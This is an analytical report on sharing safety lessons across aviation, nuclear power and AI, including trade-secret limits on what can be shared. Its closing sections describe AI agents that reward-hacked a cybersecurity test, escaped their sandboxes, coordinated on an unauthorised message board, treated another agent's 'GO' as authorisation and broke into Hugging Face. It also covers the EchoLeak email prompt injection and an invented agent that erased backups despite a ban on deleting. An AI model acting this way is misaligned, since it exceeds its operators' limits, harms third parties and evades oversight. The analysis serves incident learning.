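| Source | Period | Close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and the airlines' data pool, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically (included in the row above) | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | FAA and ASIAS |
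| Airline pilots' voluntary reports to their employers | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | Army |

The 15,214 encounters made up 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport, and most were not near-collisions. The rules allowed pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by sight, and the radar data don't show when they were doing so. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. They averaged about 26 a year, while airline pilots reported about 18 close calls a year. The two sets may not contain all the same events, but they suggest that voluntary reports gave a reasonable idea of how often aircraft came dangerously close.

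Nobody put these sources together before the accident. The FAA had a system designed to pick out risky encounters from radar data, but did not routinely add up the results by location. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, contributed to ASIAS and checked its results every month. But it had no access to the radar measurements, the data it could see were three to six months old, and it had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. In one FAA analysis, 49% of the helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened had exceeded the height limit at least once.

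One common measure even made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a device that issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It did so on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the device issues no such instructions below 900 feet, where there would be too many false alarms, so the measure did not count encounters at the height where Route 4 crossed the approach.

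People who worked at the airport had noticed the danger. After a near miss in 2013, air traffic staff formed a group to discuss helicopter traffic. The group recommended moving or removing Route 4, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. In April 2024 an airline pilot described a close call in a report to NASA and asked for better separation from helicopters along the river. Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on the safety data, also found in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. Laws that protect reporters from prosecution do little to reduce that fear.

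The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. It listed poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. Better sharing might have helped PSA and the Army, but the FAA already had enough information to act. Within two months of the collision, it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts.

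### The 83% fall in airline risk

The collision was so shocking partly because US airlines had become extremely safe. Supporters of shared learning most often cite an 83% fall in the risk of dying on an American airline flight between 1998 and 2008. The industry and government had founded CAST in 1997 to cut that risk by 80% in ten years.

ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* explains how CAST measures it:

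fatality risk = (sum, over all accidents, of the share of people on board who died) / (number of flights)

The measure counts each accident as the share of people on board who were killed, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5, whatever the size of the aircraft. It excludes hijackings and other attacks. From 1987 to 2000, American airlines had 77 accidents that killed someone on board or destroyed the aircraft. Together these counted as 43.9 full planeloads of deaths over about 118 million flights, or roughly one planeload for every 2.7 million flights. An 83% fall from that level would mean one for every 16 million.

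CAST also put the total reduction in risk from its safety projects at 73% by late 2007. Its analysts took past accidents, weighted them by severity and estimated how much each new project would have reduced the risk of each one. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, described this method in AeroSafety World (2007). According to the same article, the risk of fatal accidents "declined 73 percent", which is easy to confuse with an observed fall in accidents or deaths, but the figure is CAST's own estimate of how well its measures work.

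The FAA presents the 83% as a fall in the risk itself, but does not give the rates for 1998 and 2008. The choice of years greatly affects the result. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, accidents and attacks involving American airlines killed one person in 1998, 531 in 2001, three in 2008 and 52 in 2009. Comparing only 1998 with 2008 would show deaths tripling, so the 83% presumably comes from averages over several years.

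Chance has a large effect on accident counts this small. Suppose an industry averages two fatal accidents a year. About 41% of years will have one or none by chance, so a useless programme could easily seem to have halved the risk in its first year. If a programme did halve the risk, about 26% of years would still have two or more accidents. CAST also started just after an unusually bad period, in which 13 major accidents killed 841 people in 30 months, so some improvement was likely even if the programme had no effect.

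Longer periods still show a large fall. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 13.9 full planeloads of deaths in 23 years, or about 0.6 a year, compared with 3.1 a year from 1987 to 2000. This is a drop of around 80% if the newer count, like the older one, excludes attacks. The NTSB's fatal accident rates, quoted in AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020), also fell sharply after 2001.

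It is harder to say how much of this was due to CAST. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities", and it required one of the most important improvements, the terrain warning device. Worldwide, the risk of death per passenger boarding fell by about half, from one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to MIT News. The American fall was larger, although the two measures differ. The risk on American domestic jets had barely changed between the decade to 1986 and the decade to 1996, so something seems to have changed in the United States around the time CAST began. But China and other countries adopted some of CAST's measures, so the worldwide trend doesn't show what would have happened without CAST.

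Even if CAST deserves much of the credit for the 83% fall, confidential reports can have played only a small part before 2008. CAST's first team, which studied crashes into terrain, worked from ten detailed accident reports by investigators in several countries. It listed 106 possible remedies, and a second team chose the practical ones. CAST only later moved towards studying incidents, and ASIAS did not open until 2007. The fall is therefore better evidence for sharing thorough accident investigations than for pooling reports of near misses.

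### Do organisations learn from each other's failures?

Researchers can partly get around the rarity of accidents by following many organisations over many years and checking whether failures at one are followed by better results at others. The main studies use statistical models that allow for other differences between organisations:

| Study | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), *Learning from Complexity* | Accidents and incidents at US airlines, 1983–1997 | Airlines with a narrow range of services improved more after accidents with varied causes; those with a wide range learned from other airlines |
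| Kim and Miner (2007), *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others* | US commercial banks | Banks were more likely to survive after other banks had failed or nearly failed |
| Madsen and Desai (2010), *Failing to Learn?* | Organisations launching rockets into orbit, worldwide | Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the knowledge faded more slowly |
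| Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* | US airlines, 1990–2007 | Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but only after near misses that were obviously dangerous |

Kim and Miner's result may not reflect learning, because a bank may do better after a rival fails simply by taking over its customers. Their finding on near-failures is less open to this explanation, since a bank that recovers is still competing. The study of rocket launches is less relevant to sharing, because its main result compares failures with successes, not one organisation's lessons with another's.

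The 2016 airline study, the most relevant to incident reporting, found no improvement after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The encounters over the Potomac were probably of this kind. Each time an airliner landed safely after passing close to a helicopter, controllers and pilots had a little more reason to regard the arrangement as normal.

These studies support the idea that organisations can learn from each other's failures. But airlines and banks can read about a rival's disaster in the news, and none of the studies compares firms in a confidential sharing programme with similar firms outside it. Their effect sizes measure how performance changes as failures accumulate, so they cannot be used to estimate how many accidents a programme like ASIAS prevents.

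The same problem is worse in nuclear power, because every American operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members to compare them with. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell after Three Mile Island. INPO began work in those years, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and companies had a financial reason to keep their reactors running.

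The broadest evidence comes from *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), which covers about twice as many nuclear accidents and incidents as the best earlier collection. In its data, the yearly rate per reactor of accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. WANO was founded three years after Chernobyl, so the timing is consistent with a benefit from shared learning, though new regulations and better equipment could also explain the drop. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level. But the most expensive accidents became more extreme, and a few of them account for most of the total cost. Operators may have become better at preventing common failures, which give them plenty of events to learn from, than the rare ones that do the most damage.

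## Can a lesson be useful without revealing the technology?

A company will share a lesson more readily if it can keep its technology to itself. Several of the failures described so far suggest that it usually can. A one-sentence notice might have kept the pumps running at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft's competitors could check the age of their own signing keys without seeing any of Microsoft's code. In both cases the causes were largely procedures, assumptions and missing checks, which companies with very different products often have in common.

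A lesson may be hard to separate from the technology when the failure comes from the design itself. Chernobyl's control rods could speed up the reaction they were meant to stop, and the excessive flattery of OpenAI's model may have come from a particular combination of training changes. Recipients may also want proof of the cause, which is hard to give without access to the system. Knowing that something fails can also be worth money to a competitor.

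How much design detail recipients need depends partly on whether they operate a system or design one. Operators need to know how the system behaves. Chernobyl's operators needed a warning that shutting down the reactor with too few control rods in the core could cause a power surge, and that warning would not have revealed how to build a reactor. An engineer designing a different reactor would need to know why the surge happened. Airlines and power companies mostly run machines that others designed, so a description of the behaviour is often enough for them. Frontier AI developers design their own models, so they will more often need an explanation of the cause.

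### Knowing what does not work

American law can protect negative know-how, the knowledge of what does not work, as a trade secret. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985) is a model law that most states have adopted. It defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The official comment includes information with "commercial value from a negative viewpoint", such as the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. An influential 1939 summary of the law had limited protection to secrets in active use, which excluded failed experiments, according to *Severed Knowledge* (2025), a note by the law firm Jones Day.

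Ferzacca (2020), in *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, imagines an industry looking for a stronger adhesive, with ten promising compounds to test. Suppose that exactly one works and that each test costs $1 million. A company testing them in random order will need an average of 5.5 tests, costing $5.5 million. If it learns which six compounds a competitor spent $6 million ruling out, it will need an average of only 2.5 tests and save $3 million.

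A safety warning can reveal commercially valuable information. If a compound explodes when heated, warning other companies helps them protect their workers, but they also learn which compound to drop. The warning can't be edited to remove the commercial advantage, because the safety lesson is the same fact. A warning about a sticking valve only helps competitors avoid an accident, because they already use the valve.

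The best-known dispute over negative know-how is Waymo v. Uber. Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, accused Uber of using secrets taken by an engineer Uber had hired. One of the eight disputed secrets was negative, Courthouse News reported, and Waymo put the cost of learning what did not work at $50 million. A competitor can use such a secret without copying anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Jury Instruction on Damages Based Only on Acquisition* gives the example of a company that takes the lesson and avoids developing an apparently fruitless technology. The two companies settled during the trial in February 2018 for $245 million in Uber stock, so no jury decided whether Uber had used a secret in this way.

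In a tentative jury instruction before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2017) would have let engineers take "practical lessons" to a new employer, but not specific engineering solutions that qualify as trade secrets. This distinction is close to the one between layers 1 to 4 of an incident report and layer 5, the design detail. But the judge left the jury to decide which category a given piece of knowledge belonged to, so a company could not be sure in advance.

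AI companies have gone to court over the same boundary. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge held that asking new employees to talk about their past work was not the same as encouraging theft. So some lessons probably pass between developers whenever engineers change jobs, even if the companies have not agreed to share them.

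Trade secret law also affects how widely a company can share a lesson. Under the comment to the Uniform Act, a trade secret ceases to exist once the main people who could profit from it know it. A company that tells all its competitors about a failed approach therefore gives up its trade secret claim to that knowledge. Controlled disclosure to licensees does not end the claim, so a small group bound by contract could share the lesson and keep it secret from everyone else.

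Ferzacca proposes such a group. Each member would regularly send its failed approaches to an independent body. Experts there would check that the submissions were useful, remove the names and put the information into a standard form. Members who sent nothing useful would receive nothing, or would have to pay. Where members compete directly, each would contribute only after making a breakthrough of its own, so that it kept a head start. Ferzacca concedes that editing could not remove every clue to a member's methods, equipment and budget. These clues are worth most in a field where nobody is sure which approach will work, because they show what a competitor is trying. Parts of frontier AI research fit that description better than the adhesive industry does.

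### What airlines learned after the first 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. In both accidents a faulty sensor reading activated the same flight-control software, so the 132 days between them are a hard test of whether a lesson can be useful without revealing the technology.

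The software was called MCAS, for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made the aircraft more likely to stall in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

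Pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because their manuals left it out. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2023), Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet. It told the FAA that MCAS could act only during a rare high-speed manoeuvre, and did not correct this after an employee realised that the software also acted at ordinary speeds. Boeing's motive for the omission seems to have been mainly to keep training short and the aircraft cheap to adopt, not to hide the software from its competitor Airbus.

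Boeing first warned airlines in a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA made the warning binding the next day, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) explained that one sensor reading too high could cause repeated nose-down commands, loss of altitude and a possible crash. It described this hazard without naming MCAS. Airlines could keep flying but had three days to add a procedure to their manuals, as AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max* reported. Pilots were to cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, then move it by turning a wheel by hand. On 10 November Boeing sent airlines another message, which named MCAS and described when it operated.

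| Information | When airlines learned it | Would it help Airbus copy the design? |
|---|---|---|
| One bad sensor could push the nose down repeatedly | 6–7 November 2018 | Hardly |
| What pilots should do | 6–7 November 2018 | No |
| The name of the software and when it acts | 10 November 2018 | A little |
| The FAA's estimate, from December 2018, of about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life without a fix | After the second crash | No |
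| Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to this failure amid the other alarms it set off | After the second crash | No |
| The code, and Boeing's methods of testing and certification | Not published | Yes |

Airlines could brief their crews on the directive, and Ethiopian Airlines said it had done so. According to Ethiopia's investigators, the crew did cut the power to the motor. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance and flying very fast, and the crew could not turn the wheel against the force of the air. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The directive mentioned that pilots could use the motor to ease the forces before switching it off, but it did not warn that the wheel might be impossible to turn afterwards. The NTSB, which took part in the Ethiopian investigation, maintained that a crew could have recovered by following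 the existing procedures and controlling their speed. Both accounts can be right, since a procedure that works in calm conditions may fail when several alarms are sounding.

The FAA's *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), published after both crashes, listed seven safety issues, including the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight-control software and replaced the 2018 directive, which had dealt mainly with how crews should respond. Airlines could not repair the software themselves, so until then their only complete protection was to stop flying the aircraft. The FAA's risk estimate would have helped an airline or a foreign regulator make that decision, and it contained no engineering secrets. The 737 MAX therefore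 supports the view that a lesson can be shared without revealing the design, but it also shows that even a good warning to users is a poor substitute for a repair that only the designer can make.

The dispute over the repair offers evidence for the opposite view. FlyersRights, a passengers' group, asked the FAA for the documents behind its decision to let the MAX fly again. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or blacked out most of them. Boeing argued that the documents would show competitors its design details and its testing and certification methods, and that even the tables of contents were a "roadmap" to those methods. The FAA told the court that any further text it could release would be fragments that meant nothing by themselves, and the court sided with the FAA.

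That ruling is weaker evidence than it may appear. The court considered whether the documents were confidential, not how useful they would be for safety. The documents were also written to prove that a new design was sound, which requires far more detail than explaining why the old one failed, as the court did in a few sentences.

But outsiders need the detail if they want to check the repair, not just learn from the failure. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) uses the FlyersRights case to illustrate a general problem: nobody can tell whether a secret conceals something dangerous without examining it, and it stops being secret once the public has examined it. A judge or an agency can examine it in private, but often lacks the resources for a rigorous analysis.

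### How accident investigators handle secret designs

The NTSB brings manufacturers into its investigations. Under 49 CFR Part 831, it can name companies as parties if they can supply useful technical knowledge. The parties contribute engineers and data, but may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Their staff may tell their own company what it needs to know to prevent another accident, but they need the NTSB's approval to release findings to anyone else.

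A company that gives the NTSB trade secrets can mark them and ask the agency to withhold them. The NTSB can still publish the information if public health or safety requires it. By law, it must generally notify the company first and hear its objections, unless the delay would be dangerous. Investigators can therefore study the whole design and publish only what they need to explain the cause of an accident and support their recommendations.

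Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, so American rules did not govern the final reports. But the NTSB published its own recommendations in September 2019. The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to unwanted MCAS commands, but had not tested how they would cope when a faulty sensor also set off other alarms. Any manufacturer can check for the same mistake, and the finding reveals none of Boeing's code.

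A weakness of this arrangement is that the engineers who understand the design best work for the company that may be at fault. The NTSB reduces this problem by including other parties, such as the airline and the pilots' union, who have different interests and can challenge the manufacturer's account.

### What investigators of AI incidents need to see

Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division of information for AI agents. An incident report would include the exact model version, a redacted log of what happened and a description of the tools the agent could use. The developer would keep the complete logs, training records and scaffolding code, and show them to investigators on request. After a severe incident, investigators might also get access to the model's internal workings, perhaps at the developer's offices.

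Other developers need much less. The first two columns below follow Ezell and colleagues, and the third is an inference from them.

| Evidence | What it can tell investigators | What other developers need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of user prompts, web pages and other inputs | What the agent had been asked to do and what it had read | The kind of input that set off the failure |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | Whether the instructions had gaps or encouraged the behaviour | The gap, without the wording |
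| Reasoning traces and actions | Whether the agent missed something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out a good plan badly | The kind of mistake, and any early sign of it |
| Tool access, permissions and errors | What the agent was able to do, and whether a tool failed | Which permission was too broad, or which check was missing |
| Training records and change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the fault | The kind of change that needs testing |
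| Settings and access to the model | Whether the failure happens again under the same conditions | Whether it did, and how often |

A lesson can be less useful when only the outline of a failure is public, as happened with a flaw called EchoLeak. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices described what could happen but not why the assistant followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues point out that it may have mistaken them for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two weaknesses need different fixes, and a competitor reading the notices would not know which one to look for.

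Even full access may not settle the cause. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision, and the logs may no longer exist. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if they broke its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Investigators who started six weeks after an incident could find the main evidence gone. Sidhu and colleagues consider the analysis of AI incidents to be still in its infancy.

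*Mind the Gap*, a security paper by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, observes that the main types of attack on AI generally do not depend on a particular model. One developer's experience is therefore likely to be relevant to others, even if their designs differ. But the paper also finds that an AI flaw is hard to share or reproduce without disclosing the model or its data. Of the nine collections of AI incidents it compared in June 2025, only three contained incidents that a reader could reproduce. Other developers can often act on a report they cannot verify by running the test on their own systems, but a regulator deciding who was at fault needs a report it can verify.

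### One incident at three levels of detail

The following incident is invented. Larch, an AI developer, sells an agent that manages companies' computer systems. A customer asks the agent to cut storage costs and tells it not to delete anything. Five hours later the agent changes the setting for how long the system keeps backups, and the system erases three months of them.

Larch's engineers find that the agent's record of its work had grown too long for the model to read at once. A second model regularly condensed the record, and one of its summaries left out the ban on deleting. A safety check blocked delete commands but not changes to settings that had the same effect. Larch had tested the agent only on tasks lasting under an hour.

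| Level | Text of Larch's report | Gain for prevention | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief notice | "Our agent erased a customer's backups against instructions. We have fixed the problem." | Others learn that this can happen, but not what to check | Only that Larch had a failure |
| Failure lesson | "In a long task, a summary of earlier work dropped the customer's ban on deleting. Our check looked for delete commands and missed a setting with the same effect. We had tested only short tasks. We now store bans separately, show them to the model after every summary, and check the effects of each action." | Any developer whose agents summarise their work can test for the same fault that day | That Larch uses summaries, which competitors could probably guess, and the outline of its fix |
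| Full technical account | The same, with the complete logs, the summarising model's instructions and training method, and the code of the safety check | Investigators can confirm the cause and look for others | How Larch makes long tasks affordable, the customer's data, and possible ways around the check |

Sharing the failure lesson gives other developers most of the benefit with few of the drawbacks of sharing the technology. Some drawbacks remain, because a better way of remembering instructions also makes an agent more useful, and safety research often improves capability in this way. If Larch considered its fix too valuable to share, it could leave out how it stores the bans and still tell others to test whether a summary preserves them.

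Suppose the investigation goes further and finds that Larch had trained the summarising model with rewards for brevity, and that the model had learned to drop prohibitions because the task could usually continue without them. This root cause is also negative know-how, since Larch may have spent millions learning that this kind of training backfires. Larch could still write that "rewarding short summaries can remove safety instructions", which would warn other developers without revealing the reward formula or the training data. But a useful lesson will give away more when the cause lies deeper in training. From this one, competitors would learn something about how Larch trains its models and avoid an expensive mistake.

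### Ways to separate the lesson from the design

Organisations can protect a design by editing the report. They can also withhold the contributor's identity and control who receives the information, when they receive it and what they may do with it.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs | Difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | The identity of the reporter or company | Nobody can ask follow-up questions once the names are gone | With so few developers, the details may show whose model it was |
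| Aggregation | The details of any one company's events | The chain of causes in each event | Serious incidents may be too few and too varied to combine |
| Limits on use | The company's commercial position | The public learns little, and breaches are hard to prove | Engineers cannot forget that a competitor's approach failed |
| Delay | The company's head start | Others remain exposed in the meantime | Models change within months |
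| Full access for investigators, with a limited public report | Everything the explanation does not require | Time, money and skilled staff | Few people outside the developers have the expertise |

De-identification works best when many organisations have similar events. Nobody can tell which of dozens of airlines employed a crew that misread a chart, but a report about an agent with an unusual feature might fit only one developer. De-identification also protects the reporter more than the technology. If Larch's full technical account appeared without the company's name, competitors could still copy the method.

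Aggregation suits frequent events, such as the unstable approaches that ASIAS counts across millions of flights. Reporting only that 12% of AI incidents involved "loss of instructions" would conceal Larch's design completely, but it would also omit the faulty safety check, which other developers most need to know about. Aggregation is better for deciding which problems to investigate than for explaining them.

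Companies can share more detail if recipients promise to limit how they use it, because the sensitive information doesn't have to be removed. The Traffic Light Protocol restricts who may see a report, and members of the Frontier Model Forum also accept limits on what they may do with shared information. Ferzacca proposes that members may use shared failures only for research and development, and that a company may sue another that breaks this rule. This works when misuse can be traced, as with a copied document, but it would be much harder to prove that a competitor had quietly dropped a line of research after reading about another company's failure.

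Delaying a lesson protects a commercial lead, but it is dangerous when others may already have the same fault. If Boeing and the FAA had waited six months after the Lion Air crash to issue any warning, the warning would have come after the second crash. A company can avoid most of this danger by sending the warning and immediate precautions at once and delaying only the explanation of how it solved the problem.

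Investigators with full access can decide case by case how much detail an explanation needs, which a fixed redaction rule cannot do. They can also test the developer's account before others rely on it. This makes investigation the best method for serious incidents caused by a system's design or training, but it is too slow and expensive for the hundreds of minor events that ordinary incident reports can cover. It also requires outsiders to trust the investigators instead of the developer. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth, and that outsiders cannot easily hold a small group accountable if only its members have seen the evidence. They suggest releasing some of the incident data to the public or regularly reporting trends to an oversight body.

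## What have AI developers learned from each other's incidents?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the repository of AI software, during a test. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar, and by the next day it had found three break-ins it had not known about. OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August, so Anthropic was acting on a preliminary account. The evidence that other developers learned from the announcement is weaker. Several other incidents became known late or through outsiders.

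### The break-in at Hugging Face

This was a control incident, an event in which an AI agent, uninstructed, takes significant actions that break limits set by its operator. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a secret string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Each agent should have worked alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble back to the spring:

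| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. It uses an internal service meant only for installing software, which grows into a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team notices both the internet access and the message board |
| 26–27 June | Agents in ExploitGym runs gain administrator access to the service. A security alert follows, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
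| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads the service and it fails. Security staff find signs of intrusion, rebuild the service and close the gaps they know about |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on dozens of its servers and download four private code repositories |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
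| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the agents. Credentials in the agents' files match ones that Hugging Face had already replaced |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

People at OpenAI saw some of the precursor events in May and June, but the leaders who handled the failure in July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security fault, repaired it and let testing resume. As at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, the warning did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, that some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

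Hugging Face's disclosure also helped OpenAI. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and gave no sign of an outside victim. Staff made the connection by comparing their findings with Hugging Face's. By then, a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, had come across material that the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access on 19 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

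### Four patterns of behaviour

OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed to the incident:

1. **Reward hacking**, which means getting a high score in an unintended way. The agents looked for answers online instead of solving the tasks.
2. **Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.** Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.
3. **Unauthorised communication.** Agents with separate tasks pooled their discoveries and divided up the work.
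4. **Adopting goals from other agents.** One agent reasoned that it should not harm Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on.

Not every agent joined in. Some read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left.

The report's data on the second pattern cover ExploitGym's 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

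This suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat, but longer working time could also explain the cheating, since agents work longest on tasks they can't finish. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. A competitor can act on either explanation without knowing anything about OpenAI's models. It can remove tasks that nobody has solved, cap the time agents spend on them, or reward agents for reporting that a task is broken.

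The other patterns originated in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI also believes that the agents' habit of leaving each other notes came from legitimate training in teamwork.

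The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the correct flag, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

### What the report gives away

OpenAI's report covers the first four layers of an incident report at length and the fifth hardly at all:

| Layer | What OpenAI published | What it left out |
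|---|---|---|
| 1. What happened | A timeline from April to July, with times to the minute | The name of one affected service, called "Organization 1" |
| 2. Conditions | Unsolvable tasks, very large reasoning budgets, a service that all the agents shared, and training that had rewarded similar behaviour | How much of each model's training was of this kind |
| 3. Failed defences | Product safeguards switched off, no monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in these tests, unknown flaws in the sandbox, and warnings that did not reach the right people | Why the team that noticed the message board in May did not get a response; OpenAI was still reviewing this |
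| 4. Fix | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, new training and clearer rules for stopping a test | Little |
| 5. Design detail | An internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol", trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things | Size, data, rewards and training methods |

Another developer could use most of this, for example by extending its monitoring from products to internal tests, or by making sure that staff who handle security alerts hear about odd behaviour in training. One of OpenAI's new rules would have changed what happened on 27 June, when the test continued by default. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

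The lesson is weakest on training. Competitors now know that rewarding persistence and teamwork can have this side effect, but not how much of that training is too much. As in the invented Larch case, a more precise answer would reveal how the company trains its models.

OpenAI's claims about its fixes also need some caution. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. Both figures come from tests on an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely, so they are weaker evidence of how well the same measures would work against a new kind of failure.

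OpenAI separately told JFrog, the maker of the software-installation service, about the flaws that the agents had discovered, and helped it test repairs. Coordinated disclosure worked much as it does when human researchers find flaws, even though AI agents had found these by attacking the system.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.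 Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. At first they worked from about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records with the agents' full written reasoning. The investigators estimate that these covered slightly more than 90% of what agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

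The outsiders could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Redwood Research lists several topics as excluded, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The outsiders therefore examined layer 1 and some of layer 2. For layers 3 and 4, readers depend mainly on OpenAI and on the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped to validate OpenAI's key findings. CrowdStrike was among the experts brought in to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues found that this arrangement often keeps the causes of a break-in from being written down, but OpenAI published the causes in this case.

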